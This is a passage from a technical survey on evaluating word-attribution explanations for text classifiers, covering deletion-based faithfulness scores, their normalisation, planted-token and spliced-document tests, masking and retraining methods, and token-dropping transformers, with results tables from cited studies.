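$$f_3=0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4),\qquad f_4=0.7(x_1\land x_2)+0.3(x_3\land x_4).$$

The sign $\lor$ means that either input is enough, and $\land$ means that the model needs both. For $f_3$, deleting $x_1$ does nothing because $x_2$ is still there. The best order for comprehensiveness removes that pair first and gives falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. For $f_4$, removing one input from each pair brings the output to zero, so the falls are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925. On sufficiency, where lower is better, $f_3$ has the advantage, with a best possible value of 0.325 compared with 0.65 for $f_4$.

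The model with redundant inputs, $f_3$, can't score above 0.6 on comprehensiveness, while $f_4$ can't score below 0.65 even with the worst possible ranking. A redundant review should have the same effect as $f_3$, making sufficiency look good and comprehensiveness look bad regardless of the quality of the explanation.

The two measures can also favour different rankings for the same model. In $f_3$, the ranking $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ has the best comprehensiveness (0.6) and a sufficiency of 0.4. Moving $x_3$ to second place improves sufficiency to the best possible 0.325, because the top two inputs now cover both pairs, but lowers comprehensiveness to 0.425. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, which tests whether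 the attributions predict how much the output changes. The paper argues that the measures assess different properties of an explanation, so the choice between them needs a reason. Sufficiency suits someone who wants a short excerpt that supports the label, while comprehensiveness suits someone who wants all the evidence that the label depends on.

### The normalised score and the rankings it changed

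Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any deletion order could reach for the same model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

The correct attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, the best possible values.

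Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every deletion order, which Edin and colleagues did only for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used a beam search, which builds an order word by word and keeps the $B$ best partial orders at each step. When $B$ is 1, the search for the lowest value is the same as the backward selection in SIS, because both always mask the word whose absence leaves the output highest. A beam of 5 was enough for most of the models. With that beam, a 231-word review takes about 267,000 runs of the model, compared with 231 for the raw score. For BERT, each 512-token text took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor.

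The tests covered twelve publicly available transformer classifiers, five collections and eight attribution methods. The AOPC limits differed widely between classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

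Edin and colleagues measured how much the rankings changed by computing Kendall's correlation between the raw and normalised rankings. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Texts | Ranking of classifiers, comprehensiveness | Ranking of classifiers, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
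|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| News topics (AG-News) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On IMDB, normalising hardly changed the order of the classifiers for comprehensiveness. For sufficiency, the correlation of 0.72 means that about one pair of classifiers in seven changed order. On the single sentences, more than one pair in four did. The low figure for news topics is weaker evidence, because it compares only three classifiers and the limits settled only with a beam of 1,000.

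Short texts show the effect most clearly. Edin and colleagues plot one attribution method's scores for two classifiers on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The raw comprehensiveness scores were 0.61 and 0.51. Rescaling with exact limits changed them to 0.69 and 0.84, so the explanations with the lower raw score were closer to the best possible ones.

They suspect that long texts hide the effect because most words don't matter, and the steps that remove them dilute the average. A simple calculation supports this. If one classifier relies on a single word of a 231-word review and another relies equally on ten, perfect rankings give them comprehensiveness scores of 1.00 and 0.98 and sufficiency scores of 0.004 and 0.02, respectively. At this length, a tenfold difference in sparsity barely changes the raw scores.

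Real scores on IMDB were much further from the ideal, however. The highest raw comprehensiveness in their plots is 0.77. Imperfect rankings explain part of the gap. Default labels may explain another part, because when the classifier gives a review the same label as blank text, no ranking can lower the output much.

A raw score therefore reflects the quality of an explanation, but also how many words the model relies on, how it combines them and how it responds to blank text. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compare raw scores between models, and some of those studies' conclusions may not hold once the scores are normalised. Comparing several methods on one model is much safer, as the last two columns of the table indicate.

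Chen, Zheng and Ji deleted the top 20% of words from 2,000 IMDB reviews and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability.

| Who ranked the words | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| The study's own method | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |

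Nobody knows how far the best possible ranking would have lowered BERT's output, so we can't conclude from the first and last columns that every method explains BERT worse than the LSTM. The remaining 80% of the review may contain enough evidence for BERT's prediction. But LIME clearly missed words that mattered for that prediction, because it scored only 0.060 while other methods scored between 0.223 and 0.411 on the same BERT model. LIME was still among the best methods on the LSTM and the CNN.

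Even after normalising, some classifiers are harder to explain than others. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, such as the assumption that words contribute independently.

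### Documents spliced from several sources

A drawback of all deletion scores is that they depend on how the classifier responds to mutilated text. Some researchers have instead built tests in which they know where the evidence is. For example, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) used a toy arithmetic task as a sanity check for methods that explain LSTMs.

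Poerner and colleagues shuffled real sentences from a test collection, joined them in groups of ten and had a classifier label each group. If the classifier labels a group as electronics, the evidence should lie in a sentence from an electronics post. An attribution method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a sentence whose source document has the predicted label. They chose this test over human markings because a classifier may rely on words that no person would mark. For instance, the surname *Kolstad* appears 13 times in their newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics.

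The table shows the share of hits for two of the five networks. The LIME variant used 3,000 snippets of one to six neighbouring words instead of copies of the document with scattered words removed.

| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 70% | 66% | 22% | 21% |
| Length of the gradient | 67% | 68% | 25% | 79% |
| Leave-one-out | 85% | 61% | 54% | 82% |
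| Leaving out seven words at a time | 91% | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| Gradient times input | 81% | 86% | 59% | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 87% | 60% | 89% |
| LRP | 91% | 86% | 79% | 89% |
| LIME variant | 93% | 91% | 83% | 89% |

Random words do well on Yelp because there are only two labels and most of the ten sentences usually come from reviews with the predicted label. On the Yelp CNN, leave-one-out did worse than random words. Repeated praise is a likely cause, since interchangeable words can all score near zero, as in the capped network. Another possible cause is that the table's methods explain only one label's score, while praise can also lower the other label's score in a two-label network. But LRP explained the same score and reached 86%.

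For the LSTM, leaving out seven words at a time worked better than leaving out one in both collections, especially on newsgroups (77% against 54%). This improvement is also consistent with repetition, at least if the words that can substitute for each other are close together. LRP was clearly better than the gradient on the LSTM. The two methods gave almost identical results on the CNN, as expected, because they are nearly equivalent in networks of this kind.

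The length of the gradient does not show whether a word supports or opposes the label, which is a serious problem in a document that mixes praise and complaint.

In a second test by Poerner and colleagues, networks predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and a method was counted as correct if it ranked the subject of the sentence first. When an LSTM predicted correctly, LRP was correct in 86% of cases, as was leave-one-out with zeros replacing the omitted word. The LIME variant was correct in only 67%, about the same as always choosing the word before the verb, because its snippets are too short to link a verb to a distant subject. Leave-one-out presumably does well here because a sentence seldom contains another word that could substitute for its subject.

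The spliced documents show only roughly which words decide a prediction. A positive review can contain a complaint, and a method gets a hit for even a word like *the* if it is in the right sentence. The test also checks only one word per document, so it doesn't measure how good the next nine are.

### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues controlled the evidence more tightly by inserting made-up tokens into copies of real texts. They set each copy's label by a rule about those tokens and added the copies to the training data, increasing its size by 20%. In the first rule, a single token determined the label. The second rule also required another token somewhere in the text. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

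They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, the LSTM and BERT models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained without the planted texts got 50% right. Only the planted tokens could explain the difference. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in IMDB reviews of about 200 tokens.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token with context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token with context | BERT, ordered pair |
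|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 100% | 50% | 52% | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 35% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 99% | 67% | 80% | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients, starting from an unknown-word or mask token | 100% | 71% | 79% | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100% | 66% | 80% | 99% | 77% | 71% |

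Every method here easily found a single planted token in the LSTM. When there were two tokens, the same methods often found only one. A method that passes the single-token test can therefore still give misleading results when the prediction depends on a combination of words.

The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT, though it was nearly useless on spliced Yelp documents. The architecture may be part of the reason, since Bastings, Ebert and colleagues suspect that shortcuts between BERT's layers make its gradients less noisy. The tests also differ. A planted token overrides everything else in the review, and the results were similar even when it contradicted the review's real sentiment. Since no other words effectively count against the planted token, a method loses little by ignoring whether a word supports or opposes the prediction.

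Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. For single tokens in BERT, starting integrated gradients from mask tokens instead of zeros raised the share from 59% to 99%. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. For ordered pairs in BERT, using 1,000 copies in LIME instead of 100 raised the share from 44% to 70%, and using 3,000 added only one more point.

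These percentages come from a single training run per model, and the study didn't test leave-one-out, LRP or Shapley values. Its planted evidence is also less repetitive than the evidence in a real review, because nothing else in the text can replace a missing token. Planting two interchangeable tokens in the same review would add that repetition. A good method should rank both tokens at the top, while leave-one-out should miss them.

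## Does a model's reaction to a nearly empty text show how it read the full one?

Blanking out all but ten words of a 231-word review produces an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the examples an ordinary classifier learned from. The classifier still gives it a label, but training never corrected its responses to such texts, so the label may depend partly on accidents, such as the random numbers the network started with.

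The label a model gives to ten words shows what it does with those words alone. Whether the label also shows how the model used them in the full review depends on how well training prepared the model for text with most words blanked out.

### An output is an output

A common worry is that accuracy may drop after words are deleted either because information was lost or because the input looks strange to the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) made this case. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think it needs a stronger argument. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because replacing the words changed the output. A model that was familiar with masked texts would be a different model.

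Hase and colleagues accept this objection and ask instead what people take an explanation to mean. People who are told that a word was important expect that importance to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it conveys something else, such as the effect of the random weights the model had before training.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurs in the training data. Suppose two training runs both give *pleasant* a 0.90 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.30 and the other 0.80. The importance of *pleasant*, measured as the drop in probability when it is masked, is then 0.60 in the first run and 0.10 in the second, although both runs learned the same thing about the word.

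Long documents can make this problem worse. If a classifier adds up word scores and each of 221 blanks contributes 0.02, the blanks together add about 4.4 points, which would outweigh *superb* in the eight-word example from the first section.

The older networks may have some protection. An LSTM's state keeps changing even when the input is zero, but part of it changed slowly in the sentiment networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed. At the slowest rate they measured, about 80% of a word's effect would remain after 221 blanks, while the faster-fading parts would mostly disappear. Chen and colleagues padded short reviews to 400 words, so their CNN had also processed long empty stretches. But padding comes in one block, while masking leaves isolated words with blanks on both sides.

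### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues measured how much it matters what replaces removed tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on sentence pairs (SNLI) and on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. When two methods remove the same share of tokens, the one that lowers accuracy more probably produces inputs that are less familiar to the model.

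| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Cuts removed tokens out of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens | One of the two best |
| Mask token | Puts BERT's or RoBERTa's mask token in each gap | One of the two best |
| Slicing out | Deletes the tokens and closes the gaps | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2 |
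| Zero vector | Replaces the embeddings with zeros | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token for BERT on SST-2 |
| Marginalising | Has a language model fill the gaps and averages over ten fillings | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The weak result for zeros in BERT raises doubts about the L2X experiments, which also used zeros. But those experiments used a CNN, which may respond to zeros quite differently.

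The last row is less reliable because marginalising was too slow to repeat, so Hase and colleagues masked each text only once. For the other four methods, they masked each text in ten random ways and took the majority label. With 80% of the tokens removed, ten random maskings together reveal about 89% of the text, which gave those methods an advantage unrelated to the stand-in.

### Training on masked copies

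A more thorough remedy is to train the model on masked text. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. On sentence pairs, this made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked text, and the choice of stand-in then hardly mattered. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six collections.

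This method changes the classifier itself, whereas EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator. It also covers very short selections, such as 5% of a 231-word review, which is about 12 words.

Training on masked copies makes a classifier familiar with blanks, but it doesn't correct for one-sided selection, because the copies keep *random* words and a selector doesn't. If a selector shows only the favourable words of a mixed review, a classifier trained on random copies should be very confident that the review is positive, because a random sample containing only favourable words usually comes from a glowing review.

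Hase and colleagues tried training on words chosen by an explanation method, but only in the last round of training. This took a lot of computation, and the explanations kept changing as the model learned. The resulting scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models.

### Searching for small sets

They then compared ways of finding small sets in both kinds of BERT model. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. *Random search* draws sets of the permitted size, runs the model on each and keeps the best. *Parallel local search* runs ten searches at once. Each starts from a random set, swaps a kept word for a hidden one, and accepts the swap only if the score improves.

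The table shows the sufficiency score in percentage points, averaged over keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Lower is better, and a negative score means the model was more confident with the selected words than with the full text.

| Texts | LIME: ordinary / masked training | Random search: ordinary / masked training | Parallel local search: ordinary / masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
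| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 20.0 / 27.1 | −1.5 / 15.4 | −1.7 / 14.2 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 2.0 / 5.9 | −0.9 / 2.7 | −0.9 / 2.7 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 2.2 / −1.6 | −0.6 / −2.5 | −1.2 / −3.5 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | −0.2 / 0.4 | −1.5 / −1.2 | −2.0 / −3.7 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | −5.2 / −5.9 | −7.4 / −6.0 | −10.2 / −9.8 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | −16.1 / −14.9 | −17.1 / −12.7 | −20.8 / −20.3 |

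Random search beat LIME in nine of ten cases, once by less than 0.1 points, excluding SST-2, which Hase and colleagues report separately. Only parallel local search consistently beat random search, and it did so on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Random search does much better than a single random pick of words would, because it keeps the best of many tries. On short texts it can try nearly every small set of words, since a 24-word sentence pair has only 276 sets of two words and 2,024 sets of three.

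The comparison also favours the search methods because they directly optimise the score used to judge them and had 1,000 runs for each set size, while LIME produced one ranking for all four sizes. When Hase and colleagues gave the search methods 250 runs per size, LIME beat them in 8 of 24 comparisons and lost 15.

### Which scores got worse

Training on masked copies worsened the best sufficiency scores by about 16 points on sentence pairs and 3.6 points on film-review sentences. Poor searching can't explain the second figure, because when Hase and colleagues checked every possible set on very short film-review sentences, the best scores worsened by the same 3.6 points. With random search, comprehensiveness worsened on all six collections, by up to 24 points.

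Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1. Some small sufficient sets in ordinary models may therefore work partly because the model never learned to become less confident when most of the text is missing. Such a set is still sufficient for that model, but it is probably smaller than the amount of text that would justify the model's confidence. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary models because they seem easier to explain.

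In the other four collections, sufficiency changed little or improved for parallel local search. This is only weak evidence that longer documents are safe, because the question or claim always stayed visible in those collections and may be enough for a good guess by itself. The film-review sentences are closer to IMDB, and 3.6 points is a modest change.

### Inputs reduced to nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found many small sets of words that mean nothing to people. Their method, *input reduction*, estimates each word's importance from the gradient, deletes the least important word and repeats while the prediction stays the same. To find shorter inputs, they kept up to five candidate deletions at each step.

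One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph. When input reduction cut the question to the single word *did*, the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Input reduction removed *Broncos* first, although the paragraph described two teams, and the model's confidence stayed near 0.9.

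The reduced inputs averaged about two words. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the models had got right and showed paid workers the full or reduced versions. The last column gives the workers' results after a remedy described below.

| Task | Workers, full input | Workers, reduced input | Workers, reduced input after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
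| Sentence pairs, second follows from first | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Sentence pairs, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Questions about an image | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

When workers chose between a reduced input and one with the same number of random words, they were split almost evenly on most tasks.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense. Their remedy continues the training with

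$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}}H\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big).$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on normal inputs. The second rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$, where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Accuracy hardly changed. The average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, but the average reduced sentence grew only from 1.5 to 2.2. Replacing the reduced inputs with randomly shortened ones in this training did not work, which is another sign that training on random masks may not prepare a model for carefully selected words.

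These tasks exaggerate the problem for documents. Input reduction shortened only the question or the second sentence, and the model still received the full paragraph, image or first sentence. A single word such as *awful* can convey the verdict of a film review but can't pose a question. Feng and colleagues report similar results on sentiment but give no numbers.

A second model with a different design gave the same label as the first to 81.3% of 150 reduced sentence pairs, when guessing would match about a third. Apparently both models had learned some of the same associations from the data.

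### Pixels that no one can read

Input that is nonsense to a person can still be evidence for a classifier. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the backward selection from the SIS procedure to keep 5% of each image's pixels. Four people classified 100 of these images with an average accuracy of 19.2%, while the networks were almost as accurate on the reduced images as on the full ones.

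| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, which means that a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They argue that the selected pixels reflect real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on such pixels did well on new images.

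The random pixels show the out-of-distribution problem clearly. Ordinary networks did no better than guessing on them, while retrained networks got about half right, so the pixels contained information that the ordinary networks couldn't use.

However, the argument from the selected pixels has a gap. A trained network selected them to preserve its own prediction, which was usually correct. As with L2X's single pixels on handwritten digits, the *positions* of the selected pixels could reveal the class, and a new network could learn to predict the class from those positions. Accuracy after retraining would then be high whether or not the pixels' values identified the class.

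Chance in training also seems to matter. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on the pixels selected for it, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same images from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those pixels. Hase and colleagues warn about this kind of influence.

The ten-word selections from film reviews look much more sensible, since people who saw only L2X's words usually agreed with the CNN's label. A further check would be to give the same ten words to a second CNN that differs only in its random initial weights.

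Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies. Averaging several networks made the sufficient sets larger, presumably because one set has to work for all of them. Hiding a random 20% of pixels in training and testing also made the sets larger. For ResNet20, hiding pixels lowered accuracy on normal images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on distorted images from 69.4% to 75.5%.

### Removing words and retraining

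*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposes ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new model. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, retrains, and measures accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than after removing random features. ROAR trains five models for each ranking method and each share of features removed, so testing nine shares takes 45 training runs per method.

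The basic version fails when words are redundant. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A ranking may correctly put *great* first, but once *great* is masked, a retrained model can use *liked* instead, so accuracy stays high and the ranking looks bad. Their *Recursive ROAR* masks 10% of the tokens, retrains, ranks the remaining tokens again with the new model, and repeats. If the new model relies on *liked*, that word should now rank high and be masked next.

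They summarise the result by comparing two curves. Let $p(r)$ be the model's performance after masking a share $r$ of top-ranked tokens, and $b(r)$ its performance after masking random ones. The score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

It is 0% for a ranking no better than random and 100% for one that immediately lowers performance to its level on a fully masked text.

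On IMDB reviews, integrated gradients scored 32.5% for an LSTM and 35.1% for RoBERTa. The length of the gradient scored 25.4% for RoBERTa but only 3.1% for the LSTM, hardly better than random.

Retraining also introduces a leak, because the rankings explain the *true* label. If removing the top-ranked words deletes *bad* from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, a new model can learn that *bad* means praise. This makes a good ranking look worse than it is. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores. It is unclear whether tests on text have an equivalent.

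More fundamentally, every score comes from a new model. Retraining can show that a review holds other evidence after the top words are removed, but not whether the original classifier used it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test evaluates a type of model, not one trained copy of it.

### Classifiers that are used to blanks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid this problem by including masked texts in the classifier's training from the start. They leave half of each training batch intact and, for each text in the other half, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. Because every rate is equally likely, about 4% of the masked copies of a 231-word review keep ten words or fewer, whereas EVAL-X's coin flips almost never leave so few.

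They applied this to RoBERTa on 16 collections, including IMDB, and found no general loss of accuracy on full texts. When they masked everything, ordinary models did worse on average than always guessing the most common label. The specially trained models did about as well as that guess, which is the best one can expect on blank text. On a balanced collection like IMDB, a specially trained model should give a blank review a probability near 0.5, so if it is confident when a few words are visible, that confidence has to come from those words.

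The researchers also ran a statistical test comparing a model's internal activity on texts masked by importance with its activity on randomly masked ones. Only the specially trained models passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, because the test can only detect unfamiliar ones.

Because the model could now handle blanks, the recursive test did not require retraining. The table compares the scores on IMDB. A method that ignores sign ranks words by the size of their effect, whether they support or oppose the label.

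| Method | RoBERTa, retrained at each step | RoBERTa, trained once with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 25.4% | 47.8% |
| Gradient times input, ignoring sign | 16.9% | 24.7% |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring sign | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | – | 77.3% |
| Leave-one-out, ignoring sign | – | 39.8% |
| Leave-one-out, with sign | – | 130.7% |

Scores can exceed 100% because a method that uses sign first removes the words that support the true label. The words that oppose it remain and push the model to the wrong label, so it does worse than guessing. This is the same one-sided selection of words, here in a model for which blanks are normal input.

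Leave-one-out's success is more surprising, since it misses words that can replace each other. Here the test recalculates the scores after masking each 10% of tokens, so once one word of praise is masked, its substitute can rise in the ranking. Training the model on masked text probably helps too, but it is unknown by how much. Madsen and colleagues did not run the same test on an ordinarily trained model, because they consider the results invalid when a model has not been trained on masked text. Their comparison with retraining is also imperfect, and it shows almost no difference for integrated gradients on IMDB.

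All these scores come from removing important words, so they don't show how much of the ten-word result depends on unfamiliar blanks. Measuring that would require using the same selector to keep only ten words, both for an ordinary classifier and for one trained with masks. If both classifiers' predictions matched the full-document label about equally often, the blanks would not explain the ten-word result.

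## Does the finding hold for transformers, language models and longer documents?

A transformer can also give the same label when most of a text is hidden. For BERT, SIS needed about 23% of an IMDB review on average, which is more than ten words. Some studies report much smaller numbers, with only a handful of positions left in BERT's last layer. Those numbers are not comparable, because the remaining positions also carry information from the words that the network has dropped.

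### What attention does to a dropped word

A transformer starts with one embedding per token. In every layer, attention then gives each position a weighted average of information from all positions. Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, write the result at position $w'$ as

$$Z[w']=\sum_w A[w',w]\,V[w],$$

where $V[w]$ is a list of numbers computed from position $w$, and the weights $A[w',w]$ add up to 1. The standard BERT model has twelve layers, each with twelve sets of such weights, called heads. The final classifier uses only one position, a special marker at the start of the text, so attention has to bring all the evidence there.

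Suppose four positions hold one number each: 0 for the marker, 4 for *superb*, 0 for *though* and −2 for *slow*. One layer replaces each number with their average, 0.5, and a number above zero means "positive". If we hide *superb* by setting its input to zero, the average becomes −0.5 and the label flips. If we instead drop its position after the layer, the marker still holds 0.5 and the label stays the same. The prediction still depends on *superb* even though we dropped its position.

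Goyal and colleagues found this kind of mixing in BERT and called it "diffusion of information". When the final classifier used another position instead of the marker, accuracy on single film-review sentences fell by only 1.2 points on average, from 92.4%. The representations at different positions also became more alike from layer to layer.

As a result, even dropping positions at random does limited damage to accuracy once the layers have mixed the text. In one test, Goyal and colleagues kept 64 positions in the first layer, 32 in the second and 16 in the rest. Accuracy was 85.7% when they picked the positions at random and 88.3% when they picked them by attention. In *Double Trouble*, by contrast, deleting about half the words of such sentences at the input lowered accuracy to 71.4%. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough.

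### Token-dropping transformers on IMDB

PoWER-BERT drops positions to save computation. It ranks them by the total attention each gets from all positions and learns how many to keep in each layer. For RTE, a collection of sentence pairs, it kept 153 of 256 positions in the first layer and five in the last. Over all twelve layers, it processed 868 positions instead of 3,072.

Much of that saving comes from removing padding. Guan, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Transkimmer* that the average RTE example has only 64 tokens. PoWER-BERT's first seven layers each kept at least 72 positions, enough for every token of an average example. Padding also inflates the speedup on IMDB, where PoWER-BERT ran 2.7 times as fast and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.5%. Each review took up 512 positions, but the average review has 264 tokens. Across nine short-text tasks, Guan and colleagues' own model cut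 computation by a factor of 10.97 with padding counted and 2.81 without it.

Three later models choose tokens in other ways:

- TR-BERT, by Ye, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *TR-BERT*, uses reinforcement learning. It drops tokens before the second and sixth layers, and its reward is the log-probability of the correct label minus a price for every token kept.
- Transkimmer puts a small selector before every layer and trains it with the Gumbel-softmax trick that L2X also uses.
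- AdapLeR, by Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar (2022), in *AdapLeR*, trains small networks to predict each token's gradient score and drops tokens that fall below a learned threshold.

The table gives results on IMDB without the benefit of padding. For texts of this length, computation is nearly proportional to the number of tokens, so dividing 264 by the saving gives roughly the average number of tokens each layer processed.

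| Model | Accuracy, ordinary BERT | Accuracy with dropping | Computation cut by a factor of | Tokens per layer, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoWER-BERT, rerun for the AdapLeR study | 93.8% | 92.2% | 1.70 | 155 |
| TR-BERT | 94.1% | 93.6% | 2.26 | 117 |
| Transkimmer | 94.0% | 93.7% | 2.70 | 98 |
| AdapLeR | 93.8% | 91.7% | 3.21 | 82 |

These averages are far above ten, but the number of tokens needed falls steeply, from most of them in the early layers to very few in the last ones. In one film-review sentence that Guan and colleagues show, only the start marker passed through every layer, so taken literally, no words decided that prediction. However, TR-BERT and Transkimmer pass an early version of each dropped token straight to the final output, so dropped tokens are not entirely removed.

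The figures in the table therefore don't measure the size of a sufficient set in the sense of the L2X or SIS experiments. They do show that BERT can stop processing most of a review partway through and lose little accuracy.

The choice of tokens still matters. In a preliminary test, Ye and colleagues dropped tokens immediately after the fourth layer. When they kept 10% of tokens, selecting them by the model's own loss gave accuracy 9.5 points higher on IMDB than selecting them by attention. Computing the loss requires the true label, so they treat the loss-based selection as an upper bound. Some of its lead may come from favouring words that support that label, as in one-sided picking.

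### Topic, sentiment and pairs of sentences

Modarressi and colleagues ran AdapLeR on eight tasks, which gives a rough comparison of how much text each one needs.

| Task | Ordinary BERT | AdapLeR | Computation cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries by category (DBpedia) | 99.3% | 98.9% | 22.2 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 94.4% | 92.5% | 17.1 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 68.3% | 68.6% | 4.7 |
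| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8% | 91.7% | 3.2 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 92.7% | 92.3% | 1.5 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 90.3% | 89.3% | 1.5 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 84.2% | 82.9% | 1.4 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC, F1 score) | 87.5 | 87.6 | 1.3 |

Topic classification needs by far the fewest tokens. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that a single token such as *soccer* can identify a news topic, while tasks that compare two sentences need more context. AdapLeR's savings rank the tasks only roughly, because they tuned it separately for each task and accepted different losses of accuracy.

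Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern. On newsgroup posts averaging 551 tokens, TR-BERT cut computation by a factor of 4.2 while accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.4%. On questions about a paragraph, even cutting computation by a factor of 2.1 lowered F1 by 1.5 points. They explain that classification usually depends on keywords, while answering a question can take several steps of reasoning.

### Documents in which people marked the evidence

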